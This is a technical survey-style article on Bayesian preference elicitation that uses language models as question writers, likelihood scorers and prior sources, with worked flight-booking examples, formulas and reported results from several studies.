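# Bayesian preference elicitation with a language model as likelihood and question generator

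## Preference weights, Bayes' rule and two ways to elicit preferences

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants, well enough to recommend something or choose on their behalf. In the Bayesian form, a computer program assigns a probability to each of several candidate descriptions of the person's preferences and updates the probabilities after every answer. For most of the method's history, answers had to follow a rigid format, such as a rating or a choice between two items. In the 2020s, researchers began combining the method with language models so that both the program and the person could use ordinary sentences. The probabilities are kept outside the language model, where anyone can read them. Depending on the system, the model judges how well a reply fits each description, writes the questions, or does both.

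### Weights, utility and noisy choices

Suppose a traveller has two flights to choose from. A program describes each flight by its features, here low price and short journey, on a scale from 0 to 1 where more is better. The cheap flight is slow and scores (0.9, 0.3). The fast flight is expensive and scores (0.3, 0.9). Preference weights are numbers that say how much the traveller cares about each feature, and the utility of a flight is the weighted sum of its scores:

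$$U_w(x) = \sum_k w_k\,\phi_k(x)$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight on feature $k$ and $\phi_k(x)$ is the score of flight $x$ on that feature. With weights of 0.8 on price and 0.2 on journey time, the cheap flight has a utility of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78, and the fast one has 0.42.

Linear utility is a simplification. For example, a weighted sum cannot represent a traveller who minds a stop only at night, unless someone adds "a stop at night" as a feature. The simplification is useful because a few weights then predict the traveller's preferences among flights that nobody has asked about yet.

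People do not always pick the option with the higher utility, least of all when two options are close. The usual allowance for this is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a person with weights $w$ picks $a$ over $b$:

$$P(a \text{ over } b \mid w) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(U_w(a) - U_w(b))}}$$

The person is equally likely to choose either option when their utilities are equal, and almost certain to choose the better one when the gap is wide. The number $\beta$ sets how reliably the person chooses the option with higher utility. Doubling every weight has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, so the modeller cannot determine both from choices alone and has to fix the scale of the weights or the value of $\beta$. In this example the weights add up to 1 and $\beta$ is 5.

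Now let the program consider three kinds of traveller, with no reason to favour any of them.

| Traveller | Weights (low price, short journey) | Prior | Utility of cheap flight | Utility of fast flight | Chance of picking cheap flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-minded | (0.8, 0.2) | 1/3 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.86 |
| Time-minded | (0.2, 0.8) | 1/3 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Balanced | (0.5, 0.5) | 1/3 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

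### Belief and uncertainty

Each row of the table is a hypothesis about the traveller. Its prior is the probability the program gives it before some piece of evidence $e$ arrives, and its posterior is the probability afterwards. Bayes' rule connects the two:

$$P(w \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid w)\,P(w)}{\sum_{w'} P(e \mid w')\,P(w')}$$

The likelihood $P(e \mid w)$ is the probability of the evidence $e$ if hypothesis $w$ is true. If the evidence is that the traveller picks the cheap flight, the last column of the table gives the likelihoods. They add up to 1.5 and need not add up to 1, because each is calculated under a different hypothesis about the traveller. Only their ratios affect the posterior, so a program that made every likelihood ten times too small would reach the same answer. This helps a great deal when the likelihoods come from a language model.

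Entropy measures how uncertain the whole belief is, in bits:

$$H = -\sum_w P(w)\,\log_2 P(w)$$

Three hypotheses at 1/3 each have an entropy of $\log_2 3$, or 1.585 bits. Certainty would be 0 bits. A yes-or-no answer can remove at most one bit on average, so no single yes-or-no question is guaranteed to identify which hypothesis fits this traveller.

The uncertainty can also lead to bad bookings. Both flights have an average utility of 0.60 over the three hypotheses, so the program has no reason to prefer either. Whichever it books, there is a one-in-three chance that the traveller would have been better off by 0.36 with the other. Regret is the utility lost by recommending something other than the person's best option, and its expected value here is 0.12. A question is worth asking if the reduction in expected regret outweighs the trouble of answering.

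### Fixed questions and open conversation

Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, developed much of this method for deciding whether a pregnant woman should take a prenatal test that carries a risk of miscarriage. Clinicians had often applied one "universal" utility function to every patient, which led to the blanket advice that all women above 35 have the test. The model had 108 possible outcomes, too many to go through with each patient. So they treated the patient's utilities as uncertain quantities, took the prior from other patients, and at each step asked the question whose answer should most improve the decision. They stopped when expected regret fell below a threshold. On the recorded utilities of 51 women, the method needed on average between 2.3 and 3.9 questions with the looser of two thresholds and between 5.9 and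 9.0 with the stricter one, depending on the mother's age. The longest case took 16 questions.

Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, pointed out a weakness in picking one question at a time. If no single answer could change the recommendation, every question looks worthless, even when two answers together would change it. Boutilier treated elicitation as planning a whole sequence of questions, with a penalty for each question and some chance of a wrong reply. Guo and Sanner (2010), in *Real-time Multiattribute Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Pairwise Comparison Queries*, designed their method for online shops, where they thought a customer would not wait more than a few seconds for the next question. They represented uncertainty about each weight with a bell curve and asked only which of two items the customer preferred.

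The arithmetic in these systems is sound, but their questions can be hard to answer, and the answers can carry little information. A typical medical question, as Chajewska and colleagues describe it, asks the patient to imagine a pill that either cures a condition or causes a painless death, and to say whether she would take it at given odds. Comparing two products is much easier, but Austin, Korikov and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation*, object that people cannot sensibly rate or compare items they do not know, and in a large catalogue they know very few. A forced choice between two options also yields at most one bit per turn, a limitation that Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues (2026), in *GUIDE*, still find in most current Bayesian systems. A traveller who could say "I'll have a baby with me, so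 please, no changes" must instead convey this through a series of choices between flights.

A language model can take that sentence as it stands. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) prompted a model to interview people and then predict their choices from the transcript. Such a design gives no probability that the traveller is price-minded, and so no basis for deciding whether another question is worthwhile. Austin and colleagues suspected that a model working alone would also dwell on whatever it had just heard. They picked out a dialogue in which GPT-3.5, after one encouraging answer, pursued the same theme and then asked an identical question twice in a row. This is weak evidence, since it is a hand-picked example from an old model. The missing probabilities are a more serious problem because the design itself leaves them out. A newer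 model may well have some implicit sense of its own uncertainty, but a developer who only prompts it has no number to check.

### Dividing the work

Hybrid elicitation keeps the older method's table of probabilities and gives the language to a language model. One round, for the traveller above, goes like this:

1. Believe. The program holds the three weight vectors, each with its current probability.
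2. Ask. The language model writes some candidate questions, and the program selects the one whose answer should reduce uncertainty most.
3. Hear. The traveller replies in any words at all.
4. Score. For each weight vector in turn, the language model estimates how likely a person with those weights would be to give that reply. The result is three numbers.
5. Update. The program multiplies each prior by its score and rescales the products so that they add up to 1. This is ordinary arithmetic and needs no language model.
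6. Recommend. The program computes the expected utility of every flight under the new posterior. It offers the best one if the belief is firm enough, and otherwise returns to step 2.

Systems differ in how much of this they leave to the language model. In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024), the language model proposes the features and puts the questions into words, while a Bradley–Terry formula does the scoring. Keeping the weights explicit also lets the person correct them. In *From Weights to Words* (2026), after each choice, the program shows people what it would infer, in sentences they can affirm or edit.

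Most of the risk is in step 4. Bayes' rule can be applied to any scores, so if they bear little relation to how people with those weights really talk, the posterior will be precise but wrong.

### From an instruction to a preference

*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) carefully tested the idea behind step 4 before general-purpose chat models were common. The idea is that a sentence is evidence about weights because some people are more likely to say it than others. The paper starts from the remark "I'd like the JetBlue flight". Read literally, this is an instruction, and an assistant that books the right flight has understood it. The assistant can also treat the booking as evidence about the customer's preferences, but if the JetBlue flight was the more expensive one, it may conclude that the customer likes paying more.

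Lin and colleagues noticed that the wording settles part of this. The customer could have said "the expensive flight" and did not. The airline was evidently what mattered, and the customer may still prefer a lower price, other things being equal. Their likelihood for an utterance $e$, given weights $w$ and the set of flights on offer $C$, therefore has two parts:

$$P(e \mid w, C) = \alpha\,P_{\text{action}}(e \mid w, C) + (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{reward}}(e \mid w)$$

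The action term treats the sentence as a way to single out a flight. For each flight on offer, it multiplies the probability that a person with these weights wants that flight by the probability that they would use this sentence to identify it, and sums the results. The reward term ("reward" here means utility) treats the sentence as a description of the person's tastes, regardless of which flights are on offer. The number $\alpha$ sets how much speakers care about getting this booking right rather than teaching the assistant something for next time. Lin and colleagues set it to 0.5. At $\alpha = 1$, a sentence is only a way to identify a flight, so "the JetBlue flight" and "the expensive flight" count as the same evidence whenever they identify the same flight equally well. At $\alpha = 0$, the assistant would learn almost nothing from "the one on the left".

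Pairs of online workers played a booking game to test the model. The "customer" received secret weights on eight flight features, each weight taking one of five values from −1 to 1. This allows 390,625 possible sets of weights, or about 18.6 bits of uncertainty. In each round the pair saw three flights, and the customer gave an opening description. The "assistant" could then guess which flight to book, gaining 25 points if right and losing 100 if wrong, or give up 20 points for another description. This gave customers a reason to say things that would stay useful in later rounds. The game produced 2,568 utterances, including "anything but american" and "one stop that is short", which is partly an instruction and partly a statement of taste.

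Accuracy was the share of new three-flight sets in which the inferred weights picked the customer's true favourite, and guessing would score 33%. The full model reached 59.1%, compared with 57.8% for the reward term alone and 52.8% for the action term alone, which stands for the earlier practice of inferring a booking from the words and then preferences from the booking. Most of the gain therefore came from treating people's words as descriptions of what they like, and the mixture added only 1.3 points. The mixture helped more in long games. Customers kept mentioning the same few strong preferences, while each new set of flights tested all eight features, so bookings kept adding evidence after customers had begun to repeat themselves.

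None of these figures is high. A program that knew three of the eight weights exactly, and nothing about the others, would score 60.2%. Lin and colleagues also evaluated on the 91 games in which the players had scored best, so the customers in the test were unusually good at explaining themselves. The experimenters had given these customers their weights, and people may talk differently about their own tastes.

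The most useful result for hybrid systems is a comparison in the appendix. Lin and colleagues tried two ways of training a network to skip the likelihood and predict the weights directly from the sentence, $P(w \mid e)$. These got 53.6% and 52.7%, against 59.1% for the model that computes how probable the sentence is under each set of weights. That model probably did better because, as in the JetBlue example, a probability over sentences takes into account what else the speaker could have said. This is one result in one small domain, but it favours asking a language model how likely a reply is from a person with given preferences over asking it what the person wants.

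Lin and colleagues' scorer was far narrower than a modern language model. It used small networks built on the text encoder BERT and trained on the game itself. It compared each utterance with a fixed list of short sentences from the training data instead of with everything a person might say. The system also didn't ask questions, and Lin and colleagues left using the posterior to choose them for later work.

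Later researchers have replaced the narrow components with general language models. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2024) prompts a language model to role-play a person with each candidate goal, and takes the likelihood from the probability the model assigns to the real person's words. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) reuses the utterances from the booking game and has GPT-4 mark which of the eight features each description makes relevant. Flight choice is still used as a test. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) compares language models with an ideal Bayesian assistant that recommends one of three flights, where the traveller's hidden weights are now on departure time, duration, number of stops and price.

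## What the system holds beliefs about, and where the prior comes from

The flight example had only three hypotheses, and most real travellers will not match any of them exactly. The builder of a working system has to decide what a hypothesis should look like, because the program can never learn a preference that none of its hypotheses can express. The builder also has to set the starting probabilities, which completely determine the first recommendation and affect later ones until the person has given enough answers to outweigh them.

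### Forms of belief

The simplest kind of belief assigns a probability to every possible set of preferences. *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (Cui and Lin, 2026) describes an agent that bargains with another camper over packages of food, water and firewood. Each camper privately ranks the three items, and a package is worth 5, 4 or 3 points depending on its item's rank. There are six possible rankings, so the agent's belief about the other camper is six probabilities, and the program can update each one with Bayes' rule.

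This works because the game fixes the points. In other settings, a ranking leaves out how strong a preference is. Two travellers may both rank price above journey time and still disagree about whether saving an hour is worth $20. The number of possible rankings also grows quickly, reaching 40,320 with eight features. Cui and Lin do not claim that people's preferences are generally this simple, and they suggest continuous weights or particles for larger problems.

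Continuous weights capture how strong a preference is, but no program can list every possible weight vector. Guo and Sanner's system instead puts a bell curve over each weight. This is compact and quick to update, but a bell curve has a single peak. It cannot represent the belief that a traveller is either very price-minded or very time-minded, with nothing in between. A set of particles, each a specific weight vector with a probability, can represent a belief of any shape. Tiwari and colleagues use 200 particles, and each answer changes their probabilities but not their weights. Both methods can represent only preferences that a weighted sum can express.

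*APRICOT* (Wang, Chin and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that puts groceries into a refrigerator the way its owner likes. There are too many possible arrangements to capture with a manageable set of features, so each hypothesis about the owner's preference is a description in ordinary language. The owner first demonstrates the task, and a language model then proposes descriptions until it has a set that all fit the demonstrations. The program gives each description the same probability. After each yes-or-no answer from the owner, it reweights the descriptions based on how a language model answers the same question when playing a person with each preference. In 100 simulated cases, the robot found a preference equivalent to the true one 58% of the time, after 2.15 questions on average.

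The weakness of this form is that a finite sample of descriptions can miss the true preference, and Bayes' rule cannot move probability to a description that is not in the sample. This can happen even if, as Wang and colleagues assume, the prior gives some probability to the true preference, or at least to one that leads to the same best plan. *BED-LLM* (2025) has a similar problem with film tastes, because each hypothesis is a paragraph about a viewer and nobody can list every such paragraph.

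Austin and colleagues model a separate belief about each item, not the reasons for a preference. Each belief is a probability distribution over utilities from 0 to 1, and every reply adds to the item's tally of evidence for and against. The method needs only a written description of each item, with no list of features. But the distributions are independent, so changing the belief about one film doesn't change the belief about another. A film added to the catalogue later starts with no evidence unless the program checks the earlier conversation against the new description.

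A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole utility functions. It assumes that similar options have similar utilities, so an answer about one flat also shifts the estimates for flats like it. It can represent someone who wants about 70 square metres and dislikes both smaller and larger flats, which a plain weighted sum cannot do. Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *LILO*, use one for engineering problems such as vehicle design. The usual likelihood for a comparison is the probit, a close relative of Bradley–Terry:

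$$P(a \text{ over } b \mid U) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{U(a)-U(b)}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ is the noise in the person's choices. The exact posterior has no simple formula, so programs generally approximate it with a normal distribution centred on the most probable utility function. The model is flexible, but it has no weights that a person can read and correct. When options have many features, most have few close neighbours, so each answer reveals less about the other options.

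### Particle collapse

Particles have a problem of their own. Suppose the three travellers in the flight example are particles, standing in for all the weightings between them. The effective sample size (ESS) measures how many still count:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of particle $i$. It runs from 1, when one particle has all the probability, to the number of particles $N$, when they share it equally. Here it starts at 3. If the traveller picks the cheap flight, it falls to 2.2, and after two more such choices it is 1.4. By then the price-minded particle has 83% of the probability. If the traveller's real weights are (0.7, 0.3), the program has no particle there, and further answers will only make it more certain of the wrong weights.

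Adding particles helps only a little when there are many features. In Lin and colleagues' booking game, 200 particles could cover only about one in 2,000 of the possible sets of weights. Each bit of information roughly halves the number of particles that still fit, so 200 particles are down to one after about 7.6 bits, but identifying a customer in the game took 18.6 bits. Informative answers eliminate the most particles, which is a problem because the system is meant to let people give such answers.

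The standard fix is resampling. The program draws $N$ new particles from the old ones, in proportion to their probabilities, and makes the new ones equally likely. *Particle Filter Made Simple* (2025) gives the common rule of resampling when the ESS drops below half of $N$, which happens at the third choice in the example. Resampling removes the improbable particles but replaces them with copies of the probable ones. *Fighting Sample Degeneracy and Impoverishment in Particle Filters* (2013) describes this as exchanging one fault for another, because the more uneven the probabilities were, the less varied the new particles are.

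To separate the copies, Tiwari and colleagues shift each particle's weights at random, then accept or reject the move according to how well the new weights fit the prior and all the answers so far. This Metropolis–Hastings step requires the program to keep every past answer. It takes little computation when a formula can score any weight vector. If a language model had to judge each answer separately for each particle, moving 200 particles after ten answers would take 2,000 new judgements.

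The ESS can be misleading. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) traces the formula to a comparison of variances, meant to find how many direct draws from the posterior would give an equally precise estimate. The formula only approximates that number, and its derivation requires several assumptions. It also ignores where the particles are, so 200 identical particles can have the maximum ESS of 200, as can 200 varied particles that are all far from the truth. *Learning to Bias* (2026) therefore treats the ESS as a diagnostic to report alongside accuracy, never as a substitute for it.

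### A prior made of trade-offs

With an uninformed prior, the program's first recommendation is a guess. Chajewska and colleagues took their prior from earlier patients, and Tiwari and colleagues use a survey of investors, but a new service may have no such data. Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, get the prior from a language model instead. Their choice model is the multinomial logit, which extends Bradley–Terry to any number of options:

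$$P(j \mid w) = \frac{e^{U_w(x_j)}}{\sum_l e^{U_w(x_l)}}$$

Its coefficients are preference weights that need not add up to 1, so their overall size replaces $\beta$. A language model has little basis for guessing them directly, because a coefficient of −0.4 on travel time has no meaning outside its own model. Arcanjo and colleagues therefore ask the language model about money instead.

One of the datasets is a survey about Swissmetro, a proposed underground maglev line, in which Swiss travellers chose between Swissmetro, an ordinary train and a car. The language model receives a short profile of a traveller, such as a woman aged 39 to 54 who commutes in second class and pays her own fare. It returns three amounts in francs: what she would pay to save an hour, how much extra she would pay to take the train instead of Swissmetro if time and cost were the same, and how much extra she would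 pay to take the car on the same terms.

Suppose the answer for an hour is 30 francs. With made-up figures for the spread of times and prices, the conversion goes like this:

1. Set the coefficient on cost to −1 per franc.
2. Divide 30 francs by 60 minutes. The coefficient on time is −0.5 per minute.
3. Measure each feature in standard deviations across the options in the survey. If these are 40 minutes and 50 francs, the coefficients become −0.5 × 40 = −20 for time and −1 × 50 = −50 for cost.
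4. Divide both by 50, the standard deviation of cost. The results are −0.4 for time and −1 for cost.

In one line, with $v$ for the value of an hour and $s$ for the standard deviations:

$$w_{\text{time}} = -\frac{v}{60}\cdot\frac{s_{\text{time}}}{s_{\text{cost}}}$$

Step 4 keeps the trade-off but makes the model's predictions less certain. For this traveller, a connection that is an hour faster and costs 25 francs more is better by 5 francs. With the coefficients from step 2, that is a utility gap of 5, and the model predicts that she takes the faster connection 99% of the time. After step 4, the gap is 0.1 and the prediction is 52%. The language model supplies the trade-offs between features, and Arcanjo and colleagues choose how reliably people are assumed to act on them.

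The program centres the prior on the converted numbers, putting a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 around each one, with no correlations between features. This prior is wide enough that, in the example, it leaves about a one-in-three chance that the traveller prefers longer journeys. The fees and rates in the credit-card dataset are disguised, so for that dataset the language model rates each feature from −100 to 100 and the program divides the ratings by 100.

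### What the language model's estimates are worth

Arcanjo and colleagues tested the method on seven public datasets, with 100 people held out from each and a fairly small open-weight model, Qwen3-32B. The percentages below show how often each prior correctly predicted a person's choices before seeing any of them. The population model is a hierarchical Bayes model, which learns the average and spread of preferences from other people's choices. Here it also receives the person's profile. The last column shows how many people must be surveyed before such a model has a lower log-loss than the language model's prior (with profile).

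| Dataset | Uninformed prior | Language model, task only | Language model, task and profile | Population model | Worth in surveyed people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss intercity travel | 25.8% | 55.8% | 62.5% | 70.3% | 10 |
| Trips in London | 21.6% | 46.8% | 61.9% | 78.3% | 18 |
| New cars, US | 33.6% | 56.5% | 52.3% | 64.1% | 7 |
| New cars, China | 36.3% | 44.6% | 43.6% | 50.1% | 6 |
| Electric or petrol car, US | 48.5% | 55.9% | 53.5% | 66.0% | 18 |
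| Beer, US | 35.1% | 40.6% | 48.2% | 54.0% | 38 |
| Credit cards | 51.0% | 65.9% | 62.7% | 74.5% | 12 |

With the profile, the language model's prior beat the uninformed one on every dataset, by 5 to 40 percentage points. The largest gains, on the Swiss and London data, look better than they are because the uninformed prior did worse there than random guessing, which would score 35% and 25% respectively. At the low end, the language model's prior scored 53.5% on a choice between two cars, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

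Log-loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the option the person chose, so it penalizes confident mistakes. By this measure the prior is worth between about 6 and 40 surveyed people. By accuracy it is worth at most about six, except on beer, where the estimate is 65 and very uncertain. The log-loss figure of six people for Chinese car buyers overstates the prior's quality. The prior's log-loss there was slightly worse than the uninformed prior's (1.150 against 1.100), and it matched six people only because population models fitted to a handful of respondents are badly overconfident. A company that can survey 50 customers would usually do better to survey them than to rely on the prior.

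Leaving out the profile lowered accuracy on three datasets and raised it on four, and for most datasets it hardly changed the worth in surveyed people. Arcanjo and colleagues conclude that most of the value comes from the language model's knowledge of the task, not of the person. The model can estimate fairly well what an hour is worth to Swiss travellers in general, but is much worse at estimating how one traveller differs from another. The exceptions are understandable, since a London profile includes whether the person has a driving licence and a car, and a beer profile includes what the shopper usually drinks and pays. Some of the task knowledge may come from published analyses of these same datasets, one of which appeared in a 1995 article.

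The informed prior's accuracy advantage can be brief. On the London, electric car and beer data, the uninformed prior caught up after one observed choice. On the Swiss, US car and credit-card data, the informed prior still led by 2 to 4 points at the last step that everyone in the test reached.

### How wide to make the prior

Arcanjo and colleagues used the language model's uncertainty to set the width of the prior on the Swiss data, by prompting the model for a plausible range for each amount. Before observing any choices, the program was slightly more accurate with this prior than with the standard width, 66.5% against 62.5%. But its predictions barely improved over six observed choices, with log-loss falling from 0.883 to 0.842, while the standard version's fell from 0.853 to 0.624. The ranges had to be about 16 times wider before the program learned as fast, and at that width the initial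 advantage was gone.

Repeating the question didn't help either. Asking the language model eight times about each traveller and using the spread of its answers as the prior's width gave 70.1% accuracy at the start and a log-loss of 0.765 after six choices. The prior was again too slow to change with new evidence. The spread reflects the randomness in how a language model generates text, which is much smaller than the real uncertainty about a stranger.

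AutoElicit, an earlier method by Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi, prompts a language model directly for the mean and standard deviation of each coefficient. In the same tests, it was more accurate than Agentic-Priors (with profile) on the Swiss data and less accurate on the London, electric car and beer data. Its log-loss was worse than the uninformed prior's on six of the seven datasets, which suggests the same overconfidence.

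Data from other people can give the prior a better width. When Arcanjo and colleagues kept the language model's estimates but took the spread and correlations from the population model, the first predictions barely changed, but learning got faster on every dataset except the Swiss one. So a system that will ask several questions may benefit more from a good estimate of how much people vary than from a slightly better first guess at this person's preferences.

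### Priors from instructions and interviews

An instruction from the person should be a better starting point than a demographic profile. In Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein (2025), in *MAPLE*, the person begins by describing the route they want, for example a safe and scenic one with no hurry. The features are ten named concepts, such as safety, speed and scenery. A language model turns the instruction into a set of weights, several times over. The program then extends these samples to a prior over all possible weights:

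$$P(w \mid \text{instruction}) \propto e^{-\lambda\, \bar d(w)}$$

Here $\bar d(w)$ is the average distance from $w$ to the sampled weights, and the designer chooses the number $\lambda$. Weights near the language model's suggestions are likely, and weights farther away are less likely but never impossible. Even if the language model gave the same answer every time, the prior would still have some width, so it would avoid the false precision that Arcanjo and colleagues found in repeated answers.

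Mahmud and colleagues also tried asking for a minimum and a maximum for each weight. The program treated all values inside the range as equally likely and all values outside it as impossible, so if a range excluded the true weight, no later evidence could correct the error. The sampled weights did better in both test environments.

After giving the instruction, the person compares pairs of routes and may explain each choice. A Bradley–Terry model gives the likelihood of each choice. The explanations go back to the language model along with the instruction, and a random walk over weight vectors then samples the new posterior. *MAPLE* thus uses the language model to infer what the person wants, which was the weaker of the two approaches in Lin and colleagues' booking game, and does not compare this with the alternative.

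The baseline was B-REX, a Bayesian method that learns from comparisons alone. After five comparisons on the routing task, B-REX predicted 79% of new preferences correctly, against 85% for MAPLE with a small Mistral model and 88% with GPT-4o. Planning with the learned weights instead of the true ones worsened the result by 0.66 for B-REX, 0.34 for MAPLE with Mistral and 0.22 with GPT-4o. Further comparisons hardly changed the ratios between MAPLE's weights, so the language instructions had already determined most of the trade-offs. This was partly because the people were simulated and their instructions were generated from the true weights, so every instruction contained much of the information MAPLE had to learn.

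A language prior can go wrong, as it did in a second task with a simulated household robot. With GPT-4o-mini, MAPLE was about as accurate as B-REX (83% against 82%), but its extra cost was higher (3.90 against 1.40). For some instructions, the language model had produced badly wrong weights, and five comparisons were not enough to correct them. These failures are not visible in the average accuracy. Instructions can also mention something outside the list of concepts, a problem Mahmud and colleagues leave mostly to other methods.

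*Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space* (Eichelbeck, Voigt and Althoff, 2026) starts with a language model interviewing people who are looking for a flat, since they may not be able to give a clear instruction. The interview produces firm limits, such as a maximum rent, and a ranking of features by importance. The program then draws a weight for each feature from a bell curve whose variance is proportional to one over the feature's rank. Other things being equal, the weight of the fourth-ranked feature is typically half the size of the first's. As printed, the formula centres every curve on zero, so a high rank makes a large weight more likely but doesn't determine whether it is positive or negative. It is unclear how the prior comes to favour low rents over high ones.

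The program represents its belief as a Gaussian process, which has no weights to put a prior on. So it picks five random pairs of flats, uses the sampled weights to choose one flat from each pair, and feeds in the results as if the person had answered. The person then makes up to 25 real comparisons. To help the Gaussian process learn more from each comparison, a neural network first compresses each flat's 12 features into six numbers, which the Gaussian process takes as input. The procedure is a form of preferential Bayesian optimisation, which searches for the best option using only comparisons.

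On listings from Madrid, with language models playing four kinds of tenant, the final model ordered 61.3% of pairs correctly. When the interviewer supplied weights directly instead of a ranking, the figure was 48.8%, slightly worse than guessing even after 25 comparisons. Eichelbeck and colleagues report the difference between these two figures as a 25% relative improvement. A handwritten prior, the same for everyone, reached 60.5%, which is well within the margin of error of the final model's result. They suspect that this fixed prior did well because all four simulated tenants wanted low rents, and that it would do worse with a more varied population. That is plausible, but on this evidence the interview added almost nothing to a sensible default. The results do give a good reason to ask a language model for a ranking rather than exact weights.

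A person's corrections can also serve as a prior. In *From Weights to Words*, each editable sentence represents a range of values for a weight, giving its sign and rough size. The person's edits set the centre of a bell-curve prior over the weights, and the program fits the weights to both this prior and the person's choices. Changing "cares a lot about price" to "cares a little" moves the weight towards a smaller value, but enough later choices can move it back.

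## How a language model turns a sentence into evidence

Suppose that, once the prior is set, the traveller first says, "I'll pay more to be home by dinner." To apply Bayes' rule, the program needs numbers, which a language model can supply in two ways. In a scoring method, the model rates how well the remark fits each hypothesis, and the program uses the scores in place of likelihoods. In a parsing method, the model converts the remark into a statement about the weights, for example that the weight on a short journey should rise by 0.3, and the program treats that statement as a noisy measurement.

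### One remark, three scores

Suppose a language model scores the remark at 0.05 for the price-minded traveller, 0.60 for the time-minded one and 0.25 for the balanced one. The program multiplies each prior by its score and rescales the results so they sum to 1.

| Traveller | Prior | Score | Prior × score | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-minded | 0.333 | 0.05 | 0.017 | 0.056 |
| Time-minded | 0.333 | 0.60 | 0.200 | 0.667 |
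| Balanced | 0.333 | 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.278 |

The products add up to 0.30, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. Uncertainty falls from 1.585 to 1.13 bits. The fast flight now has an expected utility of 0.71, against 0.49 for the cheap one, and booking the fast flight has an expected regret of 0.02, down from 0.12. On these scores, the remark favours the time-minded traveller over the price-minded one by 12 to 1, twice the odds from an actual choice of the fast flight.

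The score of 0.60 is a quasi-likelihood, a number that takes the likelihood's place in Bayes' rule without being the probability of the utterance. The true probability that a time-minded traveller would say exactly these words is tiny, because people could express the same thought in thousands of ways. Only the ratios between the scores affect the posterior, so any scoring method should be checked for anything that could distort those ratios.

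The simplest method is to have the model rate how well a sentence fits each possible set of preferences. Cui and Lin do something close to this for the six possible rankings in their bargaining game, using a fine-tuned eight-billion-parameter Llama model. They call the result a compatibility function and do not claim it is a calibrated likelihood.

### The probability of the words

Language models already assign probabilities to text, so a program can also take the likelihood directly from them:

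$$\log P(e \mid w) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, w)$$

Here $x_t$ is the $t$-th token of the remark (a word or part of a word), $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and the prompt describes a traveller with weights $w$. The program feeds the model what the traveller actually said and adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens, without having the model generate any text.

This is the only score discussed here that is literally the probability of an utterance, but much of it has nothing to do with preferences. *FreqBLiMP* (2026), a test of grammatical knowledge in language models, uses the same sum without a persona. It cautions that the sum mixes grammaticality with how natural the sentence sounds, how expected its words are and how long it is. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) separates the probability of the message a writer intends from the probability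 of the form it takes, errors included. Applied to a traveller, that separation looks roughly like this:

$$\log P(e \mid w) \approx \log P(m \mid w) + \log P(e \mid m, w)$$

The message $m$ is what the traveller means. The first term is the evidence about preferences, and the second covers the wording. Every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. A rare word lowers the probability more than a common one, and a typo can lower it more than several ordinary words together.

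If the second term is the same for every hypothesis, it cancels when the program rescales, and a typo doesn't affect the result. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* assumes that the chance of an ungrammatical form varies little from message to message. An elicitation system has to assume that it also varies little from person to person, which is doubtful. A language model may associate "gotta b home 4 dinner" with students, and students with tight budgets. The spelling then counts as evidence that the traveller is price-minded, even though the message itself is evidence of the opposite.

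Length causes a different problem, because small differences between hypotheses add up. Suppose each token is 10% more probable under one hypothesis than under another, purely because of style. After 10 tokens the odds are 2.6 to 1, and after 30 they are 17 to 1. A talkative traveller would get a more confident posterior without revealing any more about their flight preferences. Dividing the sum of the log probabilities by the number of tokens removes this effect, but also the extra weight that a long and informative answer deserves.

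### Playing the person and answering yes or no

A program can avoid most of these problems by restricting the reply to one word. In APRICOT, the refrigerator robot described earlier, Wang and colleagues have a language model play a person with preference $\theta$ and answer a yes-or-no question $q$. The likelihood compares the model's scores for the two possible answers:

$$P(\text{yes} \mid q, \theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\ell_{\text{yes}} - \ell_{\text{no}})}}$$

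The numbers $\ell_{\text{yes}}$ and $\ell_{\text{no}}$ are logits, the raw scores that a language model converts into probabilities. The formula gives the share of "yes" in the combined probability of the two words. If the model gives 0.72 to "yes", 0.08 to "no" and the rest to other words, the likelihood of a "yes" is 0.9. The paper calls these numbers logits in its text but writes them as probabilities in its notation. If the exponents were probabilities, the formula could never give either answer more than 73%, and the belief would move slowly however clear the answer was.

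The score measures how a person with preference $\theta$ would answer this question. The answer's length and spelling no longer matter, since every hypothesis assigns probabilities to the same two words, "yes" and "no". But the method only works directly for closed questions. If a traveller replies "yes, unless it means changing in Frankfurt", either the traveller has to choose "yes" or "no", or the program has to drop the condition.

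*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses a similar role-play for 20 Questions, in which the model pretends to have a particular object in mind. It reads token probabilities from ordinary models, but some models do not expose them, so it prompts reasoning models to state the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as numbers. It then discards any object that gives one of the answers so far a probability of 0.2 or less. This cut-off suits a guessing game with definite answers, but it would be risky for preferences, because one careless "no" could permanently eliminate the right hypothesis.

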